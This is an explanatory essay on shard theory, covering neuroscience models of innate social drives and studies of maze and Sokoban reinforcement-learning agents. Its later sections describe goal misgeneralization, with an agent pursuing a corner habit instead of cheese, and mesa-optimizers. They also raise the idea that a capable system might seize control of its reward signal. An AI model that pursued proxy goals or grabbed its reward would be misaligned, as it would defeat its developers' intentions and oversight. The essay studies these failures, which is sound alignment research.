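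Better evidence would have to show how genes influence values. If genes act mainly by changing the strength of a few general rewards, measures of those rewards should account for much of the genetic similarity in twins' values. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* offers a starting point. Among 831 pairs of twins, heritability was 44% for novelty seeking and 36% for "reward dependence", which is largely about needing other people's warmth and approval. However, the study measured these traits with a questionnaire and did not measure reward circuits.

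Temperament also seems too weakly related to political attitudes to be the main way genes affect them. According to *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, the largest correlations between the standard five personality traits and political attitudes are typically 0.2 to 0.3. Even a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in attitudes, much less than most estimates of their heritability. Either genes affect political attitudes mainly in some other way, or personality questionnaires don't measure the rewards that shape those attitudes.

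Another test would be whether different values share genetic influences. Genetic differences in a small set of crude rewards should affect many values at once, whereas specialised adaptations for different problems should have more separate genetic influences. The findings so far are mixed. Earlier studies cited by Kandler and colleagues found that authoritarianism and a preference for social hierarchy share substantial genetic influences. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* treats attachment and political outlook as separate systems, but finds that each shares genetic influences with trust and altruism. Either result could fit Byrnes's view, but separate influences would be harder to reconcile with Pope and Turner's description of the reward circuitry as crude.

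Differences in experience could also help separate the explanations. If Byrnes is right about Alice, her genes should have little effect on her politics until she has encountered authoritarian ideas, however old she is. If a political disposition matures at a certain age, it should appear even in people who have heard little about politics. Researchers would need to compare twins of the same age who had very different amounts of exposure, because Byrnes also thinks inborn rewards change as people mature, as sex drive does at puberty.

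All of these tests are indirect. Turkheimer writes that researchers know essentially nothing about how genetic differences produce differences in complex human behaviour. A more direct study would measure how strongly young twins respond to particular rewards, such as praise or winning, and then follow them until they have moral and political views of their own.

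## Embarrassment and compassion: how innate social drives might work

Suppose a man wakes up hungover, reads a text he sent to a colleague the night before, and feels terrible. Shard theory implies that this bad feeling will make him less likely to send such a message again. But what produces the feeling is unclear. Nobody has hurt him or even replied, and text messages are too recent for evolution to have given him a circuit that detects embarrassing ones. Pope and Turner describe inborn circuits for things like sugar and smiles, but they did not know how such circuits could produce jealousy when a reader asked them.

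Byrnes has been trying to explain social feelings of this kind since 2019. He published his main answer in November 2024 as *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. A third version came out in May 2026 and still presents the answer as a sketch.

### How a thought can set off an inborn reaction

Byrnes calls this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. The term comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how the symbols in a thinking system come to refer to things in the world. In the brain, the symbols are learned concepts, which the cortex stores as unlabelled patterns of activity. The steering subsystem has to react appropriately to some of these patterns, even though genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will form them.

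Even if genes could predict which brain region will hold a concept, that would not be enough to explain social emotions. Jun might tell a woman that Xiu finds her cute, or that Fang does. The two messages contain the same kinds of information, so they probably activate much the same regions, but she may feel very differently about them.

Byrnes's solution is the thought assessor, a learned predictor with a fixed connection to the steering subsystem. Each assessor predicts one inborn reaction, such as goosebumps or crying. One of them predicts how rewarding a thought will be overall, which is the job of the value function in reinforcement learning. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors. Byrnes thinks most of them are in the striatum and amygdala. In his account, a fear of spiders develops like this:

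1. A circuit in the brainstem detects something small skittering across a girl's field of view, and makes her heart beat faster.
2. A thought assessor receives signals from many neurons in her cortex and predicts whether her heart is about to speed up.
3. The brain compares the prediction with what her heart actually does. It strengthens the connections that would have improved the prediction and weakens those that made it worse.
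4. The assessor comes to respond to any thought of a spider, including the thought that there is one behind her.
5. The steering subsystem can act on the prediction as if it had detected a spider itself, so the thought alone makes her heart race.

Genes have to specify the detector, the reaction and the assessor's connection to the steering subsystem, but not which neurons represent spiders, because the assessor learns that. Turner's argument about the fear of death did not rule out less direct routes like this one.

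In the juice story, the reward came from tasting sugar. Byrnes thinks a thought can also produce a real reward or penalty, and *Social drives 1* (2025) explains why this might have evolved. Suppose only the sight of a spider brought a penalty. The girl could stop the penalty by closing her eyes, so she would learn that a spider she can't see is harmless. She avoids this mistake if believing that a spider is nearby is also unpleasant. Byrnes also holds that people soon lose a desire if it stops leading to reward.

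An assessor also has to learn from the right thought. The girl might be daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider runs past, and learning to fear Taylor Swift would be useless. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem forces her attention onto the spider, and that the assessor learns only while she is attending to what she sees.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes applies the same design to imprinting in geese. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, whenever the brainstem detects something roughly like a mother, a dedicated assessor learns what the gosling is looking at. It then permanently stops learning, and its output rewards the gosling for staying close to that object. Because the assessor never learns from food, this would explain how a bird could follow its mother but not a food it remembers, even if it stores both memories in the same region. Byrnes has not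 read the imprinting research closely and offers this only as a plausible exercise.

### Why people laugh

Laughter is one of the simplest social reactions to explain this way. In *A Theory of Laughter* (2023), Byrnes accepts the common view that laughter signals play, like the bow a dog makes before a mock fight. Play lets young animals practise for dangerous situations. A wolf pup that chases and wrestles with its siblings will probably be better at real hunting and fighting, as long as none of them mistakes the game for an attack.

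Byrnes proposes that the hypothalamus and brainstem produce laughter when a person is with other people and there is some evidence of danger but stronger evidence of safety. A baby being tickled by someone familiar meets these conditions. As the child grows up, her thought assessors learn to predict danger and safety from more abstract situations, so the danger might be that someone will look foolish. She can then laugh at a joke about a disastrous job interview, although no gene encodes the concept of a joke or an interview.

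Researchers have found circuits for play in the brains of tickled rats, according to Marblestone. Byrnes gives three reasons for his rule in *A Theory of Laughter*: it does what evolution would need, the brain could plausibly compute it, and it matches the situations in which people laugh. The third reason is weaker than it sounds, because almost any joke contains something that could count as a mild danger. One reader said a different theory better fitted their experience of making up jokes, because they looked for a clash between two interpretations of a remark and weren't trying to balance danger and safety.

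### Reading another person's feelings

Compassion is harder to explain, because the steering subsystem needs information about what someone else feels. Byrnes starts with the way people wince when they see somebody punched in the stomach. The watcher's own injuries have trained a thought assessor to predict wincing. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same neurons as "my stomach is getting punched", so the assessor responds to both, though more weakly to the first. Byrnes calls this response a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and happens without any effort to imagine the other person's point of view.

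However, an assessor that never stopped learning would lose this response. The made-up numbers below show why. The assessor adds up the weights of the active concepts. The correct answer is 1 when the watcher gets punched and 0 when someone else does, because then the watcher is unhurt.

| | After learning only from one's own punches | After also learning from other people's punches |
|---|---|---|
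| Weight of "punch in the stomach" | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Weight of "me" | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Weight of "him" | 0 | −0.33 |
| Prediction when I get punched | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction when he gets punched | 0.5 | 0 |

The assessor in the right-hand column is more accurate, but it no longer provides any information about how the other person feels.

Byrnes (2024) proposes that the brain solves this by turning off learning at the right moments. The brainstem has crude detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking, and he proposes that they switch on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). Thought assessors also let the signal come on when the other person is absent. The signal briefly draws attention away from the watcher's own body, and certain assessors learn only while attention is there, so they stop learning. Meanwhile, the parts of the cortex that represent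 bodily feelings settle on whatever fits the person being watched. The assessors' output now reflects how that person seems to feel, and the signal marks the feeling as someone else's.

Byrnes imagines a man whose boss, Zoe, enjoys bullying him. One assessor learns from what he sees and predicts that his heart will race when Zoe walks in. Another learns from his bodily feelings and responds if Zoe looks stressed. The steering subsystem therefore receives separate information about how he feels and how she seems to feel.

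Social instincts can therefore respond directly only to other people's feelings. The man may realise that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but the steering subsystem has no reactions that depend on saxophones, whereas it does have some that involve pain, pleasure and a racing heart.

### Compassion, spite and looking away

Byrnes combines these parts in what he calls the compassion / spite circuit. Leaving out some details, we can write it as:

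reward = friend or enemy × importance × how pleased the other person seems

The friend-or-enemy setting is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Importance is how strongly the encounter arouses the person, as measured by something like a jump in heart rate. Suppose a woman's close friend has a setting of 1 and an importance of 0.8. If the friend is in severe pain (−1), the woman receives a penalty of 0.8 (1 × 0.8 × −1 = −0.8). If an equally important enemy is in the same pain, she receives a reward of 0.8 (−1 × 0.8 × −1 = 0.8) and enjoys it. If a friendly acquaintance with an importance of 0.1 is in that pain, the penalty is only 0.1.

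Byrnes has only a partial account of what determines the friend-or-enemy setting. A person probably comes to count as a friend if good things happen around them, as when someone gives food to a hungry child. He expects many other inborn circuits to affect the setting. The kinship index that Lieberman and colleagues proposed could be one of them.

The circuit provides an innate basis for one of Pope and Turner's main examples. They suppose that people rescue drowning children because comforting a child has usually been rewarded with a smile. In Byrnes's model, believing that a child is suffering itself brings a penalty, which is larger if the child is in view and the rescuer's heart is pounding. People learn to help because helping stops the penalty. *Social drives 1* calls this effect "Sympathy Reward". Byrnes thinks it also contributes to moral reasoning, because it is part of why a principle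 such as preventing suffering seems appealing.

A person can stop the penalty by helping, but also by looking away or finding reasons to think that the sufferer is fine, unimportant, an enemy or not fully human. Byrnes thinks all of these happen, and that the same circuit therefore underlies both compassion and dehumanisation. The circuit can also mistakenly respond to a teddy bear. He is more puzzled by why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that people like to think of themselves as compassionate, because others would admire it.

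### Wanting to be liked

Byrnes is sure that the desire for admiration is inborn. Children want it from a very early age, even when they gain nothing from it. It seems to exist in every culture and to be almost absent in some psychopaths. He would also be much more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career. These observations make an inborn drive plausible but do not prove it, because a learned desire could also persist where it no longer brings any benefit.

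He originally thought this desire needed its own circuit, but in the 2024 paper he argues that the compassion circuit can produce it. The circuit responds most strongly when another person turns to face someone, makes eye contact or says hello. At those moments, she is usually thinking about the person she is greeting, so if she seems pleased, she is probably pleased with him. After many such moments, the person being greeted wants her to be pleased *with him*, not only happy in general.

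Byrnes therefore divides the circuit's effects into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want her to be happy | Approval Reward: I want her to like and admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want him to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight with him |

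Approval Reward explains the man's embarrassment. He pictures his colleague reading the message and frowning. Many real encounters have trained his thought assessors on what happens when someone frowns at him, so the imagined frown produces a weaker version of the penalty a real one would. The steering subsystem doesn't need to represent a text message for this to work.

This also helps explain how people can learn from a mistake long after making it if inborn circuits assign the credit, a puzzle that Udell raised. Byrnes gives the example of someone who realises that a confusing remark an hour earlier was a compliment, and feels the reward at that moment. A better understanding in the cortex can produce a new reward or penalty, which acts on whatever the person is thinking when it arrives.

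In a later essay on approval, Byrnes suggests that people may imagine how they look to others up to 10,000 times a day, because each time brings a small reward, which they feel as pride. He also uses approval to explain why people follow norms, and whose norms they follow. For example, 13-year-olds copy the habits of 17-year-olds, whom they admire, but not those of 40-year-olds. A philosophy paper, *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, similarly argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, and so passed on norms. Byrnes adds a proposal for why approval is rewarding.

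Byrnes's impression is that sympathy and the desire for approval vary fairly independently from person to person, even if a single circuit produces both. He attributes this to differences in what triggers the circuit. A woman who hardly reacts to a distant voice but reacts strongly to eye contact will get most of her social rewards when others are thinking about her, so she should care more about admiration than about other people's happiness. He predicts the same of thrill-seekers and extraverts, whom he takes to be less easily aroused, but he has not checked.

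### Evidence from mice, birds and patients

A steering subsystem with so many jobs should need many kinds of cells. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem of mice contain a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that this reflects Byrnes's division of the brain. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same cell types, so they can grow by adding copies. In the steering subsystem, the number of types rises much faster with the number of neurons than in those regions, which makes sense if each inborn reaction needs its own circuit.

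The cell counts are good evidence that the two subsystems are built differently. The interpretation is not independent support for Byrnes, since Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing. The counts also don't show how many of the cells are related to reward. Swallowing, one of the paper's examples, requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. An animal with very simple rewards would still need specialised cells for that.

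Patients provide more direct evidence that these regions affect social emotions. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made people feel despair or shame, or become extremely generous. These cases suggest that the steering subsystem helps produce complex emotions, but they don't show how a thought about a colleague would normally activate it.

Mice have inborn social drives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. But a mouse could detect isolation from the absence of touch or smell, so this drive may not need thought assessors.

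Songbirds are better evidence that a reward can depend on something the animal has learned, because their dopamine neurons compare each note with a memory of a tutor's song. Marblestone adds that the same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird is performing for a mate rather than practising alone. The reward therefore depends on both a learned memory and the social situation. Marblestone takes this to mean that the bird has something like a thought assessor for matching its tutor. But comparing two sounds is much simpler than working out what another animal feels.

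In a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, rats released only those trapped rats they were friendly towards. The compassion circuit hypothesis predicts this, but Byrnes points out that a simpler explanation is possible, since rats might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

Two other findings support parts of the general design. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to different compartments of the brain area where the flies learn associations. This suggests that even a small brain uses many separate teaching signals. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a computer model of infant learning that starts with a crude detector for one object moving another and labels the likely cause of the movement as a hand. The model can then learn to tell where people are looking by assuming that they tend to look towards hands. Simple inborn cues could therefore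 teach a more complex social concept.

No experiment has identified the complete compassion circuit in any animal. Byrnes has not located the friend-or-enemy neurons or the signal for thinking about another person, although he guesses that the signal is in the hypothalamus. To find it, he suggests locating a face detector in the brainstem, tracing the neurons it connects to, and studying them one by one. He is very confident about the inborn detectors and thought assessors, and fairly confident about his account of attention and empathy, but he considers the particular social circuits much more speculative and "oversimplified at best".

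### Envy, guilt and punishment

The most detailed published objections to the circuit are in a comment under *Social drives 1*. The commenter liked the theory but raised several cases that did not seem to fit, including envy. When a friend is pleased about winning an award, the circuit should make her pleasure feel good, yet people often feel resentful. Byrnes replied that he no longer considers envy a social instinct. He compared it to the frustration of opening a lunch bag that normally contains juice and finding none. In his account, seeing a friend with a juice box similarly reminds a person of something they want and cannot have. Because the friend has caused this unpleasant feeling, the person becomes more inclined to see her as an enemy.

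The commenter also asked why people feel compassion for an injured enemy. Byrnes replied that the friend-or-enemy setting can flip within a second or two as attention shifts. Someone who thinks about Genghis Khan's massacres and then about his talent as a leader may regard him first as an enemy and then as a friend, but never as both at once.

A third case was guilt over something that nobody else will ever discover. Byrnes thinks a person can believe that nobody will find out and still react a little to the possibility, much as someone might feel nervous sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside.

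Each answer is plausible, but the commenter felt that Byrnes was adding mechanisms to the model as he went, and could not tell whether the answers came from one consistent theory. This is a serious problem for the friend-or-enemy setting in particular, because if it can change whenever attention shifts, the theory is compatible with either compassion or spite towards almost anyone. Byrnes acknowledged the risk of inventing explanations after the fact, and described much of his reply as low-confidence brainstorming.

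In one of the experiments the commenter proposed, researchers would measure people's facial muscle activity while prompting them to think alternately about the good and bad sides of the same person. Byrnes's theory implies that signs of admiration and hostility should alternate rather than occur together. Byrnes doubted that this or almost any other psychological experiment would settle whether he was right, because he could explain either result. If people with stage fright looked more at the audience's eyes, he could say that eye contact causes the fright, and if they looked less, he could say that they were avoiding eye contact. Observations of behaviour can therefore hardly test the social part of his theory at present.

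Another reader accepted that Approval Reward explains why people obey norms, but not why they began to punish those who don't. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already see it as a sign of honesty. Byrnes suggested that the process starts with ordinary conflicts, such as two sisters who want different things for dinner. People get angry at anyone who makes their lives worse, and onlookers learn that anger shows what a person cares about. Someone who wants to impress an honest friend can then do so by getting angry at liars. The reader found this plausible, but still wanted to know how the friend-or-enemy setting changes.

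Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, criticises the leading theory of norm psychology, that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and proposes a cultural explanation that she considers better supported. Byrnes's circuit responds to how other people seem to feel and contains nothing about rules, so his view is not a typical example of the theory she rejects. In his account, norms emerge because people learn what pleases those they admire. But he does rely on an inherited social motive, and a cultural theorist could question whether it needs to be so specific.

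### How crude is the inborn part?

Byrnes has guessed that a reasonably complete description of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. He thinks an adult's desires are learned concepts that were active just before a reward, so the pseudocode would not include them. He therefore agrees with Pope and Turner that people learn most of the detail in their values.

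Pope and Turner disagree with Byrnes about what the inborn part can do. Their examples mostly have simple inputs, such as a sweet taste during hunger. The individual detectors Byrnes describes are just as crude, and the one for spiders would also respond to a centipede. But in his account, the steering subsystem combines them with predictions from thought assessors, and tracks whether someone is a friend, how important the encounter is, and whether the other person seems pleased. He also expects separate circuits for play, loneliness, love, lust and the desire to be feared.

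Some people lack some of these feelings despite learning normally, so a normal ability to learn is not enough to produce them. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes observes that high-functioning sociopaths understand the world, language and themselves, but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. He suspects that they are not easily aroused, which would weaken every reward from the compassion circuit without affecting hunger. Pope and Turner could instead explain sociopathy by saying that smiles reward these people only weakly, so sociopathy does not show how complex the missing mechanism is.

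The two views differ more clearly in a case of sudden betrayal. Suppose a woman learns that her oldest friend has been stealing from her, and the next day she hears that he has lost his job. She may be pleased, even though his happiness has rewarded her for years and his misfortune never has. In Byrnes's model, the news of the theft changed the friend-or-enemy setting, so the same circuit now rewards her for his distress. Pope and Turner would have to attribute her pleasure to other shards, perhaps ones that grew out of earlier quarrels or stories in which villains get what they deserve. Their explanation predicts that someone with little experience of revenge would feel much less pleasure, whereas Byrnes would expect it even in someone who had never taken revenge.

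## A network trained to find cheese

Researchers can list all the rewards an artificial network has received and edit one of its values to see what changes, which nobody can do with a person. In early 2023, Turner and several colleagues tested shard theory on a small network that steers a mouse through mazes on a screen.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They gave it a reward of 10 whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. The mouse started at the bottom left of the maze, and the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. After training, the mouse reliably found the cheese, but the network could have learned to go to the cheese, to the top right, or some mixture of the two.

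### The right skills and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its developers intended. In the simplest version of the maze, the cheese was always in the corner itself during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner. In another game, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. They compare this with evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who tend to care more about food and love.

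More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents are also more robust if training concentrates on levels where they fall furthest short of the reward they could have earned.

One result from Langosco and colleagues bears on whether a learner pursues its own predictions of reward. Their agents have a value function that estimates future reward and a separate part that chooses moves. In the coin game, the value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times, leaving behind the place with the highest estimate. This fits Pope's claim that a predictor can shape what a learner does without the predictor's score becoming the learner's goal.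 However, these agents use the value function only during training, whereas in Byrnes's model the brain uses a value function to judge plans as it makes them.

### When the cheese moves

Turner's team tested the network with cheese placed anywhere in the maze, as reported in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). They looked at 5,239 mazes in which the mouse had to choose at a fork between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of them. In most of the others it headed for the top right, though in some it went to neither.

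The team then tried to predict in which mazes the network would reach the cheese, using only three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network's choice therefore depends partly on the layout, although much of it remains unexplained. The network also chooses its moves partly at random, which limits how accurate any prediction could be.

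The straight-line distance to the cheese is the most interesting of the three. Suppose the cheese is ten steps from the fork in two mazes, but in one of them it lies just behind a wall. An agent that wanted cheese and disliked delay would treat the two mazes alike. This mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even though the network sees the whole maze from above. The effect resembles the pull of sweets in a supermarket aisle. Turner had proposed checking for the effect before the project began, because shard theory led him to expect it.

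The network may instead be worse at connecting distant cheese to the mouse's position, because most of its layers pass information only between neighbouring parts of the picture. The statistics don't show whether the network is less attracted to distant cheese or less able to work out where it is.

The strongest influence was how close the cheese was to the top-right corner, according to a LessWrong post that the team published in March 2023, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. The mouse would go four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another maze it would not go even two for cheese further from the corner. All its past rewards had come near the corner, so this is what one would expect if rewards strengthen behaviour mainly in situations like those in which they were received.

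A comment under the post argues that the results also count against the common view that training selects whatever goal earns the most reward. The mouse had to find the cheese to earn the reward, and reaching the top-right block was not enough. Yet it kept a tendency to go to the top right as well as a tendency to go to the cheese. Another commenter doubts that anyone held such a strict view, since a network that had memorised the training mazes would earn just as much reward.

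### Eleven channels

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The team looked through them and found 11 whose high values tracked the cheese's position in the maze.

To find out whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' values with values recorded in a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in only 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, compared with 40% when it was in a different place.

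The researchers could also redirect the mouse by editing the network. That stage of the network has 32,768 numbers, and setting just one of them, in channel 55, to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding spot in the maze and past the real cheese. This worked best near the usual route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find.

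Another technique needed no knowledge of individual channels. The team recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with the cheese present, then with it removed, and took the difference:

cheese vector = activity with cheese − activity without cheese

Subtracting this vector at every later step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. The team also made a "top-right vector" by comparing the maze with a version whose open path reached higher up. Adding it drew the mouse further into the corner. When the team both added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector, both effects occurred, which suggests that the mechanisms that draw the mouse to the cheese and to the corner are at least partly separate. But adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more drawn to the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did not keep it away from the corner.

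### Wanting cheese or seeing it

A reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation, when it might only record where the cheese is. The cheese vector gives some support to the second interpretation, because a vector from one maze usually failed in another unless the cheese was in about the same place. The vector seems to hide the cheese at one location, much as a parent might hide a juice pouch from a baby who still likes juice. However, the edited network sometimes behaved differently from one in a maze with no cheese.

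A member of the team replied that any motivation must ultimately be made up of simple operations that are not motivations. On this view, a signal about where the cheese is belongs to the cheese-seeking mechanism if it determines where the mouse goes. The reader accepted that such edits could redirect this mouse, but doubted that they would control a much more intelligent system, because nobody could reliably predict what it would do with a false belief.

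The reader's distinction matters to anyone who hopes to change what an AI system wants. It is less of a problem for shard theory, because in the juice story the baby's liking also comes to depend on a belief about where the juice is. The team's clearest result was locating the information in the network that guides the mouse to cheese, and they wrote that they did not yet understand how the rest of the network uses it.

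### What people had expected

Before publishing any results, Turner invited readers to forecast them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023). The table gives the probabilities from readers who answered with numbers.

| Possible finding | Readers' probabilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The network plans towards a single objective | 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 80% | The team rejected this |
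| It has several goals that depend on context | 15%, 20%, 60% | The team's conclusion |
| It has something weirder | 5%, 30%, 70%, 99% | Unclear |
| Editing at most 0.01% of activations can easily send the mouse to a range of places in most mazes | 1%, 10%, 15%, 35%, 40% | One edited number often works, but not for every place |

Most readers underestimated how much a tiny edit could do. One reader was 75% confident that the team would find no easy way to send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes. Turner later guessed, without measuring it, that editing about 11 numbers would work roughly 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

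The forecasts about goals are weaker evidence for shard theory than they may appear. Several readers predicted, from the training set-up alone, that the mouse would head up and to the right but turn towards nearby cheese. Whether that counts as "several goals" or "something weirder" depends on definitions, so one reader declined to give a probability. The team had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed the mazes where the mouse went to neither as exceptions. They later decided that the mouse's goals were richer than those two.

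### Goals learned one after another

The mouse had received only one kind of reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Most of the agents were trained on one goal first and a different one later. Each agent then had to choose between two objects, for 276 pairs. The training didn't determine which object they should choose, so they might have behaved erratically or just pursued their latest goal.

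Instead, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores calculated from some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the other pairs. The agent could still be following a set of influences that depend on context rather than a fixed ranking, because each figure comes from 100 mazes, and the effects of distance and layout would largely average out.

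The agents were still drawn to features of the first goal after they had moved on to the second. Old goals also affected how new ones formed. An agent that had learned to seek black crosses and then trained on red crosses came to value redness much less than it would have if the two goals had different shapes. It could already earn much of the reward by going to crosses, so it had less to learn from the colour. The simple rule in the juice example would not predict this, because it strengthens whatever is active before a reward, however well the learner is already doing.

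These results only partly support shard theory's emphasis on the order in which a learner acquires its values. A model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' preferences almost as well as one that included it. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and trained each agent once.

### From habits to plans

The cheese network has 3.5 million adjustable weights and no memory from one step to the next. It learned everything from reward, without the self-supervised learning that gives the baby in the juice story her world model. Children, by contrast, have many kinds of reward and can talk about what they want. The maze experiments therefore show that a single reward can produce several influences that depend on context, but not that human values or those of large AI models form this way. A learner with a better world model might drop the corner habit. One reader offered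 an even bet that Dreamer, a system that learns a world model, would reach the cheese in more than 90% of mazes after the same training.

Studies of agents playing Sokoban, a puzzle game, show how planning can develop from reward. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied one such agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has a memory and performs several rounds of computation before each move, but its designers gave it no separate world model or planning procedure.

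Bush and colleagues trained simple readouts to predict, from the agent's internal activity, which way it would later push a box off each square. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew from both ends and changed when the agent met an obstacle. To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the agent's activity to mark the short one as unused. With edits to the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials. Edits to a box's planned route succeeded in 80.6% of trials.

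Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar agent makes its plans. It relies on simple local rules:

1. The sight of a box or a target starts a short piece of route beside it.
2. Each piece grows by a square at a time, preferably straight on, and turns when it cannot continue.
3. An obstacle sends a negative signal back along the route, which erases the steps that led there.
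4. Where two routes for the same box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The second rule is close to Pope and Turner's description of planning as extending a promising partial plan, and the fourth resembles their "bidding". But unlike competing shards, which favour different ends, the competing routes lead to the same end.

The agent's preferences also differ slightly from its reward. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the strength of a planned route does not reflect its length. The agent usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

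Planning in this agent is made of heuristics, but it is less clear whether it developed from earlier heuristics. Bush and colleagues examined the agent after every million steps of early training and found that the clearer its plans became, the more it benefited from extra time to think. They did not trace how any particular heuristic became part of planning, or whether others disappeared.

Repeating the maze experiment with an agent that plans would help to answer this. If planning replaces heuristics, the straight-line distance to the cheese should matter less as the agent's plans improve. If planning grows out of heuristics, the agent's tendency to head for the corner might survive as one of the goals it plans for. In that case, better planning would not correct the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system that judges outcomes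 wrongly can become worse as it gets better at predicting them, because it pursues the wrong goal more competently.

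## An AI trained to value diamonds

Pope and Turner used humans, the only general intelligences known in 2022, as their evidence for how an AI might come to care about the right things. If developers understood how a child comes to care about a dog or a sister, they might be able to produce similar concerns in a machine. Many safety researchers had dismissed this idea because they thought human kindness came from many evolutionary accidents and would be no guide to a much more intelligent mind.

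Kind people show that a learner can acquire such values without anyone specifying them. How much this helps AI developers depends on what is inborn. Developers could try to copy a few crude rewards if those are enough. If children also need something like a compassion circuit or a kinship index, developers would have far more to copy, and nobody has yet worked out how these mechanisms would work in detail.

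### What reward does to a learner

A standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Many safety researchers inferred that a very capable system trained this way would want the signal itself, and might seize control of whatever delivers it. In July 2022, Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* rejected this inference, arguing that reward is a tool for changing a learner and that the learner does not necessarily come to want it.

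Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's routines for dealing with rubbish, as the taste of sugar strengthened the baby's reach for juice. If the robot later works out what the button does, it will leave the button alone because pressing it would lead to less rubbish in the bin. Most people would refuse the wire for the same kind of reason.

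Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that under their assumptions, a person would inevitably cross the world to take cocaine if nothing else was as rewarding. The theorems assume that the learner tries every possible action, but a robot that did this would soon destroy itself. Turner also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce reward-seekers, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward.

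Turner limits the claim to algorithms that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without planning. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* replied that such an algorithm can still produce a network that tracks reward. For example, a network might have to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. A network with a memory, trained on many such switches, pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its weights are no longer changing.

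This shows that a network can learn to follow reward wherever it goes. However, Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward over completing its task when it can only do one. The lever network never faces that choice, because its task is to get the payout.

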